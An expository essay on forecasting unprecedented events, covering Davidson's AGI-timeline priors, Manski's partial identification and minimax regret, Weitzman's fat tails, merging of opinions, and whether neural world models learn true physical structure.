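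This is less of a problem for an insurer with a million policies than for the engineer, who has one bridge to worry about. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for any individual case. The insurer can find out which ways of grouping customers predict claims well.

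### Davidson's repair

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to make Laplace's rule usable for something that has never happened. He wanted to estimate the probability that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without producing AGI. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. If each month is a trial instead, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Davidson objects that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and that a forecaster who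 is far too optimistic at the start will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

He therefore replaces Laplace's starting value of one half with a smaller one, 1/N, which he calls the first-trial probability. In his preferred version, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The probability of at least one success in the next m trials is then

m / (n + m + N − 1).

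Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson can also avoid the trouble with units by choosing N so that the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years is the same whether he counts in years or months.

Davidson looks for the value of N in reference classes. For three of the four he considers, the formula gives the following results for the years up to 2036.

| Class to which AGI might belong | First-trial probability | Probability of AGI by 2036 |
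|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures awaiting a solution | about 1/170 | about 6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considers them the least informative class because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He thinks the ambitious technologies are the most relevant, but his list includes only successes, so he had to adjust for that. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He chooses 300 for N, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000.

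When N is 300, the 64 failures reduce the yearly probability only from 1/300 to 1/364, so the forecast depends mostly on the reference classes and very little on the history of AI research.

Other choices also change the estimate. Davidson's central figure rises from 4% to 8% when he counts trials by growth in the number of researcher-years, and to 15% when he counts them by growth in computing power. If counting begins in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, the figure falls to about 0.2%, but it returns to about 3% if years of faster technological progress count for more. Davidson combined several versions using weights he set by intuition. His final estimate was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

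A reader who commented on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's work, rejected the approach entirely, arguing that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability that governs all the later ones. Davidson admits that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. He compared his model with some in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, and after a few decades the yearly probabilities agreed to within a factor of two, but he tried only a few such models.

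### The empiricist objection

Davidson asks what it would be reasonable for someone to believe in 2021 if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI did not exist yet. Empiricists who follow Hume object that this is more like Descartes meditating alone than like learning from experience. Hume held that we discover what causes what by observation, never by examining ideas. Davidson deliberately leaves out the most relevant observations, those of how AI systems behave, so his method would give the same probability of AGI by 2036 whether the best AI system of 2020 could write an essay or only play checkers.

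These empiricists also point to history. No blacksmith in 1450 could have foreseen the semiconductor, and historians still disagree about the causes of events they can study at length. The empiricists conclude that people should be much less confident in their views about the effects of a technology nobody has built, whether those views are alarming or reassuring, and should revise them as evidence from real systems arrives.

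Davidson largely accepts the complaint that his figure leaves out evidence. He lists the omission as a weakness, says some people consider the missing evidence the most important kind, and offers his figure as a starting point for others to update. His wide range of answers is also consistent with the advice to be less confident.

It is harder to use Hume to argue for preferring records to causal reasoning. Predicting anything about AGI from observations of today's AI systems requires an assumption about how the two are related. Past frequencies have the same limitation, because the record of other bridges helps the engineer only if she assumes that her bridge resembles them.

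### Does choosing a class smuggle in a theory?

A defender of mechanisms can go further and argue that a forecaster who groups AGI with ambitious technologies, and not with mathematical conjectures, has already decided which features of a project affect how long it takes. That decision is a theory about causes, which the forecaster has neither stated nor tested. Norton's example of bismuth and wax supports this argument, since counting samples is informative only for someone who already knows that samples of the substance are alike.

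The best reply is that choosing a class does take a theory, but not much of one. To use the record of 500 bridges, the engineer needs to believe that calculations like hers go wrong about as often as they used to. She doesn't need to know what goes wrong, so her estimate covers causes she has never thought of. To predict from a mechanism, she has to list everything that matters, and the forgotten weight of the bridge shows how easy it is to leave something out.

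She can also test her way of choosing classes. She could fix the class before looking at the outcomes, use the older half of the record to predict the newer half, and compare its accuracy with that of other classes. She can't test a causal story about a single new thing until the thing happens. And if several reasonable classes give similar probabilities, she doesn't have to choose between them. For example, if she would make the same decision at 4% as at 12%, she doesn't need to settle which class AGI belongs to.

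This reply works well when failures come from sources that many cases share, such as hurried planning or arithmetic mistakes. It doesn't justify ignoring specific knowledge. If the engineer remembers the bridge's own weight and finds that the steel would yield under the lorry, a failure rate of 1% among other bridges is no reason to let the lorry cross.

The reply is also weaker when the new case differs from all the recorded ones in a way that could matter. Suppose the bridge is made of an alloy that nobody has used in a bridge before. With no record of bridges made of this alloy, Laplace's rule would give a 50% probability of failure under the first heavy load. There are plenty of records for bridges in general, but they are informative only if the alloy fails about as often as ordinary steel. To judge that, the engineer would have to ask a metallurgist how the alloy behaves.

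## The case for giving a range instead of one probability

Even after talking to the metallurgist, the engineer may have several structures left and no good reason to choose between them. Sag may stay proportional to load up to 20 tonnes, the new alloy may begin to yield at 15, or a weak weld may open without warning. Some economists and policy analysts think she should work out what each structure implies and report the whole range of results.

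In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer with a million policies faces risk, because past claims provide frequencies. The engineer faces uncertainty in Knight's sense, which economists now also call ambiguity or deep uncertainty.

### What an incomplete record can establish

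The economist Charles Manski has developed methods for determining how much data can establish without strong assumptions. Often the data narrow a quantity to a range but cannot fix its exact value, which is called partial identification.

Suppose 1,000 bridges have each carried an unusually heavy load. Inspectors recorded the outcome for 700 of them, and 70 of those, or 10%, failed. Nobody knows what happened to the other 300. The overall failure rate is then

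0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × (failure rate among the unrecorded bridges).

The overall failure rate is 7% if none of the unrecorded bridges failed and 37% if all of them did. The range is 30 percentage points wide because 30% of the outcomes are missing.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. With 100,000 bridges and the same share of missing outcomes, it would still run from 7% to 37%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

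To narrow the range, the engineer needs either a different kind of data on the unrecorded bridges, such as insurance claims, or an assumption about how often they failed. Researchers commonly assume that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that the unrecorded bridges failed at the same rate as the others. That gives exactly 10%, but the assumption would be wrong if owners tended to hide failures. She could assume instead that the unrecorded bridges failed at least as often as the recorded ones and at most twice as often, which gives a range of 10% to 13%. Stronger assumptions produce stronger conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

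An assumption can also narrow a range by connecting several sets of data. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, that chance must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, does not affect this result. If the three ranges had not overlapped, the data would have refuted the assumption.

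When the first 20-tonne lorry drives onto a bridge of new alloy, nobody has observed any relevant outcomes, so the same arithmetic gives a range from 0% to 100%.

### Predicting what an agent will do in new conditions

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate similar ranges for AI systems. They ask how well someone who has watched an agent in one environment can predict its choices in another. They assume that the agent behaves as if it chose whatever works best under a causal model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the results of the agent's decisions in the first environment.

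In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients in its training environment, 40 have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment A works for all 40, and treatment B works for 20 of them. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at that level.

The drug changes nothing for the 40 patients who were already at that level. Nobody has observed either treatment at that level in the other 60, so A could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit every training observation. Under one, A works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. Under the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A and one with the second would choose B, but an observer can't tell from an AI's past behavior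 which model it has.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one does better under every model that fits. The table gives the smallest advantage that each treatment could have in the AI's model, measured as a difference in success rates. A figure above zero in either column would settle the AI's choice.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Smallest advantage of A | Smallest advantage of B |
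|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the AI's model is accurate in training | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the AI's model is only roughly accurate | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the recorded outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No drug, but 90% of patients in the new population have that blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
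| Something affecting blood pressure will change, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

No row settles the choice between A and B, and in the last row the training data don't help predict it. Prediction gets easier when more of the training patients resemble the new ones. If 90 patients in every 100 had already been at the relevant level, and A had worked for all of them and B for half, A's success rate would be at least 90% and B's at most 55%, so the observer could rule out B.

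Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds can tighten when the agent's model is accurate in several training environments. Knowing the causal structure helps too. In the example, the range narrows if the observer can assume that one recorded variable accounts for whatever affects both blood pressure and recovery. But no one could learn whether that assumption is true just by watching the AI in training.

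### How doubt about structure fattens the tails

Rival assumptions about structure can give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes but very different ones for extreme outcomes. The standard normal curve and the Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom are both bell-shaped and centered on zero. The chance of a value above 5 is about 3 in 10 million under the normal curve and about 8 in 1,000 under the Student t curve, which is some 27,000 times as high. Yet the normal curve puts 68% of values within one unit of zero and the Student t curve puts 61% there, so a handful of readings would hardly distinguish them.

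The second curve can arise from the first when a forecaster doesn't know how spread out the values are. Suppose she is sure that they follow a normal curve centered on zero, but has only three readings from which to estimate its standard deviation. If she estimates 1 unit and treats that as certain, she gets a 3 in 10 million chance of a value above 5 units. But the true standard deviation may be larger. If she averages over all possible standard deviations, using a common prior that favors no particular scale, she gets exactly the Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom. Just a 5% chance that the standard deviation is 5 units instead of 1 would raise her answer to about 8 in 1,000, because values from a normal curve that wide exceed 5 units about 16% of the time. With thirty readings, averaging would still give a chance about 40 times the figure from the normal curve.

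Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about structure fattens the tails of forecasts, even after Bayesian learning. He calls a tail fat if the probability falls toward zero more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme. Experience contains little information about events outside its range, so a forecaster has to rely on her prior for them.

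Weitzman applied this to the warming that would eventually result from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C but could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman gave equal weight to the 22 studies behind that statement and estimated a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from frozen soils and other natural stores, which raised the two temperatures to about 11.5 and 22.6°C. He rounded them down to 10 and 20°C and called the resulting probabilities "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

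When losses have no upper limit, a fat tail can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose there is a one in 10 chance of losing $10 million, a one in 100 chance of losing $100 million, and so on without end. Each possibility adds $1 million to the expected loss, so the total never stops growing. Weitzman called his version of this result the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, he set a limit based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilization's extinction. The policy advice then depended heavily on that figure.

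The economist William Nordhaus, who had built a leading model of the costs of climate change, accepted part of this. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many kinds of uncertainty. He explained elsewhere that infinite expected losses require both fat tails and unlimited exposure. In the dollar example, a ceiling of $1 trillion on losses leaves six terms and an expected loss of $6 million. The ceiling makes the expected loss finite, but someone choosing between the two bell curves still has no observations near 5 units to guide her.

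Weitzman averaged over his uncertainty and worked with expected values. But his argument also gives people who prefer ranges a reason to report the chance of an extreme event under several distributions, since any single figure may reflect the forecaster's assumptions more than the evidence.

### Choosing a policy without a single forecast

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a procedure called robust decision making for using such ranges. Analysts start from the available policies instead of a best forecast. They run each policy through many possible futures, often thousands, to find the conditions in which it does badly. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and compare again. The decision makers consider what each policy gives up and whether the conditions that would defeat it are plausible enough to worry about.

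Suppose a firm wants to send 20-tonne lorries over the engineer's bridge for the next ten years. The engineer considers three structures and estimates, in thousands of dollars, what each policy would cost under each one. A policy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best policy under the same structure.

| Policy | Sag stays proportional to load | Alloy yields at 15 tonnes | Weak weld opens | Largest regret |
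|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bridge as it is | 0 | 500 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Send the lorries on a detour | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Reinforce the girders | 200 | 200 | 5,000 | 4,700 |
| Reinforce the girders, inspect the welds and repair any weak one | 250 | 250 | 350 | 250 |

At first she has only the top three policies, and the detour has the smallest maximum regret. Then she notices that reinforcing the girders fails only if a weld is weak, so she adds an inspection. The new policy never costs more than 250 above the best choice, and she doesn't need to decide how likely a weak weld is.

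The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A more pessimistic rule, maximin, compares policies only by their worst results. It ranks the detour, which never costs more than 300, above the new policy, which could cost 350. Manski prefers minimax regret but accepts that when no policy is at least as good as the others under every structure, one can defend a choice as reasonable but not as optimal.

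### Are the ranges too wide to use?

Critics of giving a range say that an honest one is often too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski (2025), who favor ranges, give an extreme example in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In an American election poll in May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. With no assumption about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

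That range is too wide to plan a campaign with, but it shows how much of the usual figure of 54.4% comes from assuming that the people who did not answer were like those who did. Dominitz and Manski recommend assuming a limit on how far the two groups might differ. If support among the majority who did not answer was within 4 points of the figure for those who did, Trump had more than half of the total. If it could have been 10 points lower, the poll cannot establish that he did. Campaign staff can then look for evidence about the size of the gap, for example by following up with some of the people who did not answer.

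A range can also guide action when it leaves open which option is better. A health planner with the records from the medical example knows that A works for 40% to 100% of patients on the second drug and B for 20% to 80%. Her success rate could be up to 40 percentage points lower if she gives everyone A than if she gives everyone B, and up to 80 points lower if she gives everyone B than if she gives everyone A. If she can divide the patients, she can use Manski's formula for minimax regret, which means giving A to two thirds and B to one third. Her largest possible loss then falls to about 27 points.

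The objection does hold against refusing to make any assumptions. In a completely untested domain, that refusal would leave every probability from 0% to 100% possible, and a cautious rule might then forbid anything new. Dominitz and Manski call decision-makers who disregard credible information in this way "nihilist".

### The structures nobody listed

The list of structures is itself a structural assumption. If the engineer had not thought of a weak weld, her table would have had no third column, and reinforcing the girders without an inspection would have had the smallest maximum regret, at 200. The bridge could then have collapsed even though she had followed the procedure correctly.

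Manski concedes that decision theory deals only with possibilities that somebody has listed. The advice to list every credible possibility gives little help in deciding which ones to include, since, as he notes, the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". Dominitz and Manski think drawing up a realistic list is the part of a decision that takes intelligence, and they offer no rule for doing it.

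The best defense of giving a range is that anyone who relies on one structure has also chosen a list of structures, with only one entry. Adding a structure can widen the range of predictions but never narrow it, so the range is at least as likely to include the truth as any prediction within it. This advantage is modest and easy to overrate. Climate scientists compare dozens of models, but Manski points out that these usually come from whichever research groups chose to take part. Agreement among the models may reflect shared assumptions, so the climate could still fall outside the range of their predictions. Similarly, a range of calculated failure rates doesn't account for the chance that all the calculations contain the same mistake.

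### The case for averaging

Bayesians would keep the engineer's list but give each structure a probability and combine them:

P(collapse) = the sum over all structures M of P(M | data) × P(collapse | M).

Averaging in this way uses information about how likely each structure is, which a range leaves out. The minimax-regret rule treats every structure on the list alike, so the engineer would pay for the weld inspection even if the chance of a weak weld were one in a billion. Anyone could change her decision by adding a far-fetched disaster to the table. Bayesians also appeal to the statistician Leonard Savage's proof that a person whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions must choose as if she had assigned probabilities and maximized an expected value. And if all the structures stay in the calculation, averaging doesn't hide their disagreement. A 97% chance of a 20 mm sag and a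 3% chance of 40 mm is a forecast with two possible outcomes. Reporting only the mean, 20.6 mm, would give a figure that neither structure predicts.

Many climate scientists combine their models into a single projection, partly because they believe policy-makers want one. They have also found that the average of several models' predictions matches past climate more accurately than the individual models do on average. Manski answers that this can follow from algebra alone. Suppose two models predict 2 and 4 degrees of warming and the truth is 10. Their squared errors are 64 and 36, which average 50. The mean prediction of 3 has a squared error of 49, so averaging reduces the error slightly even though both models are badly wrong.

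Manski mainly objects that analysts often have no credible basis for the probabilities. The engineer's readings can't provide one, because they fit all three structures equally well. Suppose she gives the alloy a 9% chance of yielding at 15 tonnes. If she gives a weak weld a 1% chance, opening the bridge as it is has the lowest expected cost, at 95. If she gives it 5%, the expected cost of opening rises to 295, and reinforcing with an inspection is better, at 255.

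She can still work backwards from the average to find the chance of a weak weld at which her decision changes, which is about 4%. She doesn't need an exact probability if she can justify putting the chance clearly above or below that figure. If records of similar welds suggest a chance between 0.1% and 1%, every value in the range supports opening the bridge. If she can defend only a range from 1% to 10%, a single number from the middle would hide the fact that her evidence doesn't settle the choice, and that uncertainty may make an inspection worth its cost.

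## Does more evidence bring rival models to agree about the untested domain?

More data may not bring people to agree on the probability of something the data don't include. Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wrote in 1938 that scientific disagreements tend to disappear as new data accumulate. In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that supports this view, but it concerns only predictions about later observations in the same series.

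### When two observers must come to agree

Suppose two observers watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' rule. P and Q stand for their probabilities. After n observations, the distance between their opinions is

d_n = the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|,

where A can be any event in the whole future of the series. Mathematicians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the observers agree about everything to come and 1 if they disagree completely.

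Blackwell and Dubins proved that if P gives positive probability to every event that Q does, d_n shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If Q also gives positive probability to every event that P does, both observers can be sure that they will end up agreeing. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, say more simply that the two must agree on which events are possible.

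The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities the observers gave to the data so far. Under the condition, this ratio settles at a finite value above zero. If the observers still disagreed much about the future, later observations would keep changing the ratio, so they must nearly agree once it settles.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a coin. At first a skeptic gives heads a probability of 11% and an optimist gives it 89%, but neither rules out any long-run frequency. After 600 simulated tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, they give the next head probabilities of 63.5% and 64.7%. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, because both observers gave zero probability to any exact frequency.)

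Even then, d_n has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The observers nearly agree about the next toss but still disagree about the exact share of heads in the long run. Reducing d_n to 0.05 would take about 14,000 tosses.

If instead the skeptic were certain that the frequency is 11% and the optimist that it is 89%, no number of tosses would change either opinion, and d_n would stay at 1. Vovk proves a version of the theorem that covers such cases. Either the two forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited, meaning that someone betting at that forecaster's own odds could win without limit.

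### When the evidence cannot separate the models

Suppose models A and B give the same probability to every observation in the tested domain but contradict each other about the first case outside it. The likelihood ratio for each observation is 1, so someone who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A will still have those odds after a thousand such observations, and a colleague who starts at 1 to 9 will stay there too.

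These two people meet the condition of the theorem, since both give some probability to each model. But the distance between their predictions stays at 0.8 (90% minus 10%) until the first untested case happens, when it drops to zero. The theorem guarantees that they will eventually agree, but not that they will do so before that case happens. The engineer and a colleague who disagree about the 20-tonne lorry would agree only once the lorry was already on the bridge. If nobody ever tries the untested case, it isn't part of the series and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

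Small differences between the models can add up quickly, however. If every observation is 1% more probable under A than under B, about 442 of them will turn odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 1, because 1.01⁴⁴² is about 81. If the likelihood ratio were exactly 1, no number of observations would change the odds.

Even a high likelihood ratio favoring model A over model B may have little to do with the untested domain. A might fit the data better because its formula for familiar conditions is better, even if its claim about unfamiliar conditions is false. Bayes' rule would still raise the probability of the whole model, including the untested claim. But a model that combined A's formula with B's claim about unfamiliar conditions would fit the existing data equally well.

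### Settling on a wrong model

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none of the candidate models is true, the posterior probability concentrates on the one with the smallest average log loss as data accumulate. If several candidates tie, it may never settle on one of them, as happened to the reasoner who had only two false hypotheses about a fair coin. The average loss depends on which observations people make, so the model that becomes most probable is the one that fits best where they gathered their data.

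A car's braking distance, for example, grows roughly with the square of its speed. Suppose the true distance in meters is v²/200 at a speed of v kilometers per hour, but two testers both assume it is k × v. Their measurement errors follow a bell curve, so the best-fitting k is the one with the smallest average squared error. The table shows the k each tester would settle on after a great many tests, divided equally among the speeds listed.

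| Speeds tested (km/h) | Value of k | Predicted braking distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30 and 40 | 0.17 | 20 m |
| 60, 70 and 80 | 0.36 | 43 m |
| All six | 0.33 | 39 m |

The true distance at 120 km/h is 72 meters. Each tester becomes practically certain of a different wrong value. If they share their data, they will agree, but their prediction will still be far too short.

They could discover this mistake by plotting their results, because the line based on all six speeds gives 6.6 meters at 20 km/h, where the car needs only 2. Bayes' rule would not reveal it, since it only compares the candidates they listed. If the brakes overheated only above 100 km/h, plotting these tests would not show that either.

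### Disagreeing about what the evidence means

Two people can also share all their data and still disagree forever because they interpret it differently. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz analyzed this situation in 2016.

Imagine two analysts who want to know whether a new type of power plant has a dangerous flaw. Each month they record whether the plant had a minor fault, and over many years they find one in 30% of months. The first analyst thinks flawed designs tend to have frequent minor faults, so she considers a rate near 30% four times as probable if the design is flawed. The second thinks that staff who report many minor faults are catching problems early, and he considers the same rate four times as probable if the design is sound. In the long run,

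posterior odds of a flaw = prior odds × f(fault rate | flawed) / f(fault rate | sound),

where f is the probability density an analyst gave to that fault rate before seeing the data. If both started with even odds, the first ends with an 80% probability of a flaw and the second with 20%. Further months will measure the fault rate more precisely, but they won't tell the analysts what the rate means.

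This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. The analysts will agree almost perfectly about how often minor faults will happen, but they disagree about the hidden flaw, which is not among their monthly observations.

Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that very small doubts about what the evidence means can produce large, permanent disagreements. Whether this happens depends on how much probability each person gives to fault rates far from the ones they expected. If those probabilities fall off very quickly, an unexpected rate can be far more probable under one hypothesis than the other, and two people can disagree about which hypothesis that is.

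### Catastrophes without precedent

In 2026, a critic of precise forecasts combined several of these ideas to argue that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are non-canonical. The critic calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives it about the same value, given the available evidence. The chance of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has seen such an impact, because routine observations of orbits push every reasonable estimate toward the same narrow range.

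Artificial general intelligence is the critic's main example of the opposite. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without AGI. Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. According to the critic, both views fit the history of AI so far, so another year without a catastrophe has a likelihood ratio near 1. The critic calls this evidential screening. The data confine the probability of catastrophe to a range, and the reasoner's framework determines where in that range it falls.

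The critic also argues that changing frameworks can reverse which futures count as simple, much as changing the programming language reversed the engineer's odds. Suppose one group of models gives catastrophe a probability of 50% and another gives it 1%, and the high-risk group is 5 bits shorter to describe than the low-risk group in the first framework's language but 5 bits longer in the second's. Averaging over both groups then gives a 48.5% chance of catastrophe in the first framework and 2.5% in the second, so Bayesian averaging doesn't remove the disagreement.

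More evidence doesn't always narrow the disagreement between two frameworks, because the same news can push them in opposite directions. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in software, one person may see a dangerous new ability and another a tool for repairing the flaws. Suppose two people start at odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, and each piece of news changes the gap between their odds by 1%. If all the news narrows the gap, they need about 442 pieces to close it. If 45% of the news widens it, they need about 4,400 on average, and if 49% does, about 22,000. If half or more widens it, the average number needed is infinite.

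One objector to this argument imagines intelligent aliens whose planet no meteor has ever hit. They see one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They would be foolish to call the chance of extinction unknowable, because they know enough physics and geology to work out roughly what will happen. Similarly, the objector holds, we can learn a great deal about the risks of AI from everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics. People who argue about those risks constantly appeal to such facts and question each other's models of them.

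The critic replies that the meteor is an unprecedented event with a familiar mechanism, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. More facts won't settle that disagreement if both sides' models predict them equally well, and unlimited computing power can't supply the missing evidence.

The reply is correct if the models predict the same facts, but the critic has not shown that they do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are a weak example, as the critic partly admits, because in his paper Bostrom works out the best policy for probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% and doesn't defend a particular one. To apply the argument to a real dispute, someone would have to write down what each side expected to see and compare it with what happened.

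Under Bayes' rule, a model that predicted a result less well than its rival becomes less probable relative to that rival, even if, as the critic suggests, each side can replace the parts of its model that fail until both fit the record. If one model gave an experimental result a probability of 90% and the other gave it 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favor of the first, and revising the second model later doesn't change what it predicted.

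The contrast with the meteor is also less sharp than the critic suggests. The aliens could invent a theory that matches all their observations but says that Moon-sized meteors bounce off harmlessly, and its likelihood ratio against ordinary physics would be exactly 1. They would reject it because what they know about rocks and collisions makes it a terrible explanation, and that is a judgment about priors. If such judgments are acceptable for meteors, people can make them about AI too, though with less confidence and agreement.

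The point about simplicity holds as a warning, but the invariance theorem only puts an upper limit on how far two languages can differ. It doesn't show that two real frameworks come near that limit. The point about opposite updates also holds, since Acemoglu and colleagues proved something similar more carefully. But in this simple model, the wait for agreement grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2w) as w, the share of news that widens the gap, approaches one half. That is much slower than the faster-than-exponential growth the critic claims. The model also assumes that people never learn which interpretations of the news have worked better.

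The critic also objects that some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and no finite period of observation can establish that a loss is permanent. This is a good reason to forecast something more definite, such as whether a billion people will die from a given cause before 2100, but it doesn't show that such a forecast is impossible.

### Does accurate prediction show correct structure?

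Machine-learning researchers have good reasons to doubt that very good predictions show a model's structure is right when nobody has tested it against a rival. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a problem they called underspecification. They trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start the training. The networks performed equally well on held-back data from the same source, but differently on new kinds of data, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was not in the training set.

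*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them, which would be like the step from Kepler to Newton. Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems.

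They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict each next position. On new solar systems, the network accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

The researchers then trained the network further on small amounts of data about a different quantity and looked at how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have given similar answers for planets with similar masses, positions and velocities. It often didn't, and it often gave similar answers for very different situations.

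The researchers also trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which should be proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. A program then searched for a formula that matched the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong. One depended only on the mass of one body. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

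In a similar experiment with the board game Othello, networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that such networks keep enough detail for their task and lose some of the rest, as people do when they plan a route through a maze.

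Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, dispute the method, arguing that the additional training damaged what the network had already learned. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and used a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal activity. Across 50 tests in unfamiliar conditions, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After additional training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. They note that this training used stars of only one mass, which may have led the network to discard information it needed elsewhere.

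This is good evidence that Vafa and colleagues underestimated what the network contained. It doesn't show that the network used the force to predict orbits, because information can be present without affecting the prediction. Neither result shows what the network would do in an arbitrary new situation.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of structure by changing how many past positions a network received. They also gave the networks exact coordinates, where the original experiment had sorted positions into 7,000 bins, and added random errors to the training data so that the networks would learn to correct their own errors. When a network received only the last two positions, a linear formula could recover the force from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force but 0.998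 for the measurements of the ellipse.

The network that fitted ellipses predicted ordinary orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing between the two networks on that basis would have chosen Kepler's structure. But if a spacecraft fires its engine, its earlier ellipse no longer predicts its path, while the law of force still applies. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to predict better under radically new conditions, though this is speculation, not a result of their experiment. They also supplied the crucial assumption that the last two positions should be enough, which they knew from physics.

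Errors can remain hidden even when the conditions stay the same. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of network to predict pendulums and springs one step ahead, then let them continue for 400 steps from their own predictions. One kind calculated each new position with learned equations of motion. Its average error for a simple pendulum was 0.22 radians, against 0.88 for the network without them. The comparison favors the first network somewhat, because it was also trained on the pendulum's acceleration. They found that getting a physical quantity right inside a network improves its long forecasts only if the network also uses that quantity to calculate what happens next.

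### What would settle a dispute

To settle a particular dispute, the two sides need an observable case for which their models give different predictions, and both must accept in advance that the case is relevant. The critic of precise forecasts similarly recommends looking for an early event that both sides expect before the catastrophe, such as sustained transmission between people before a new pandemic. The two sides must also agree on which model the event would support, or they may update in opposite directions.

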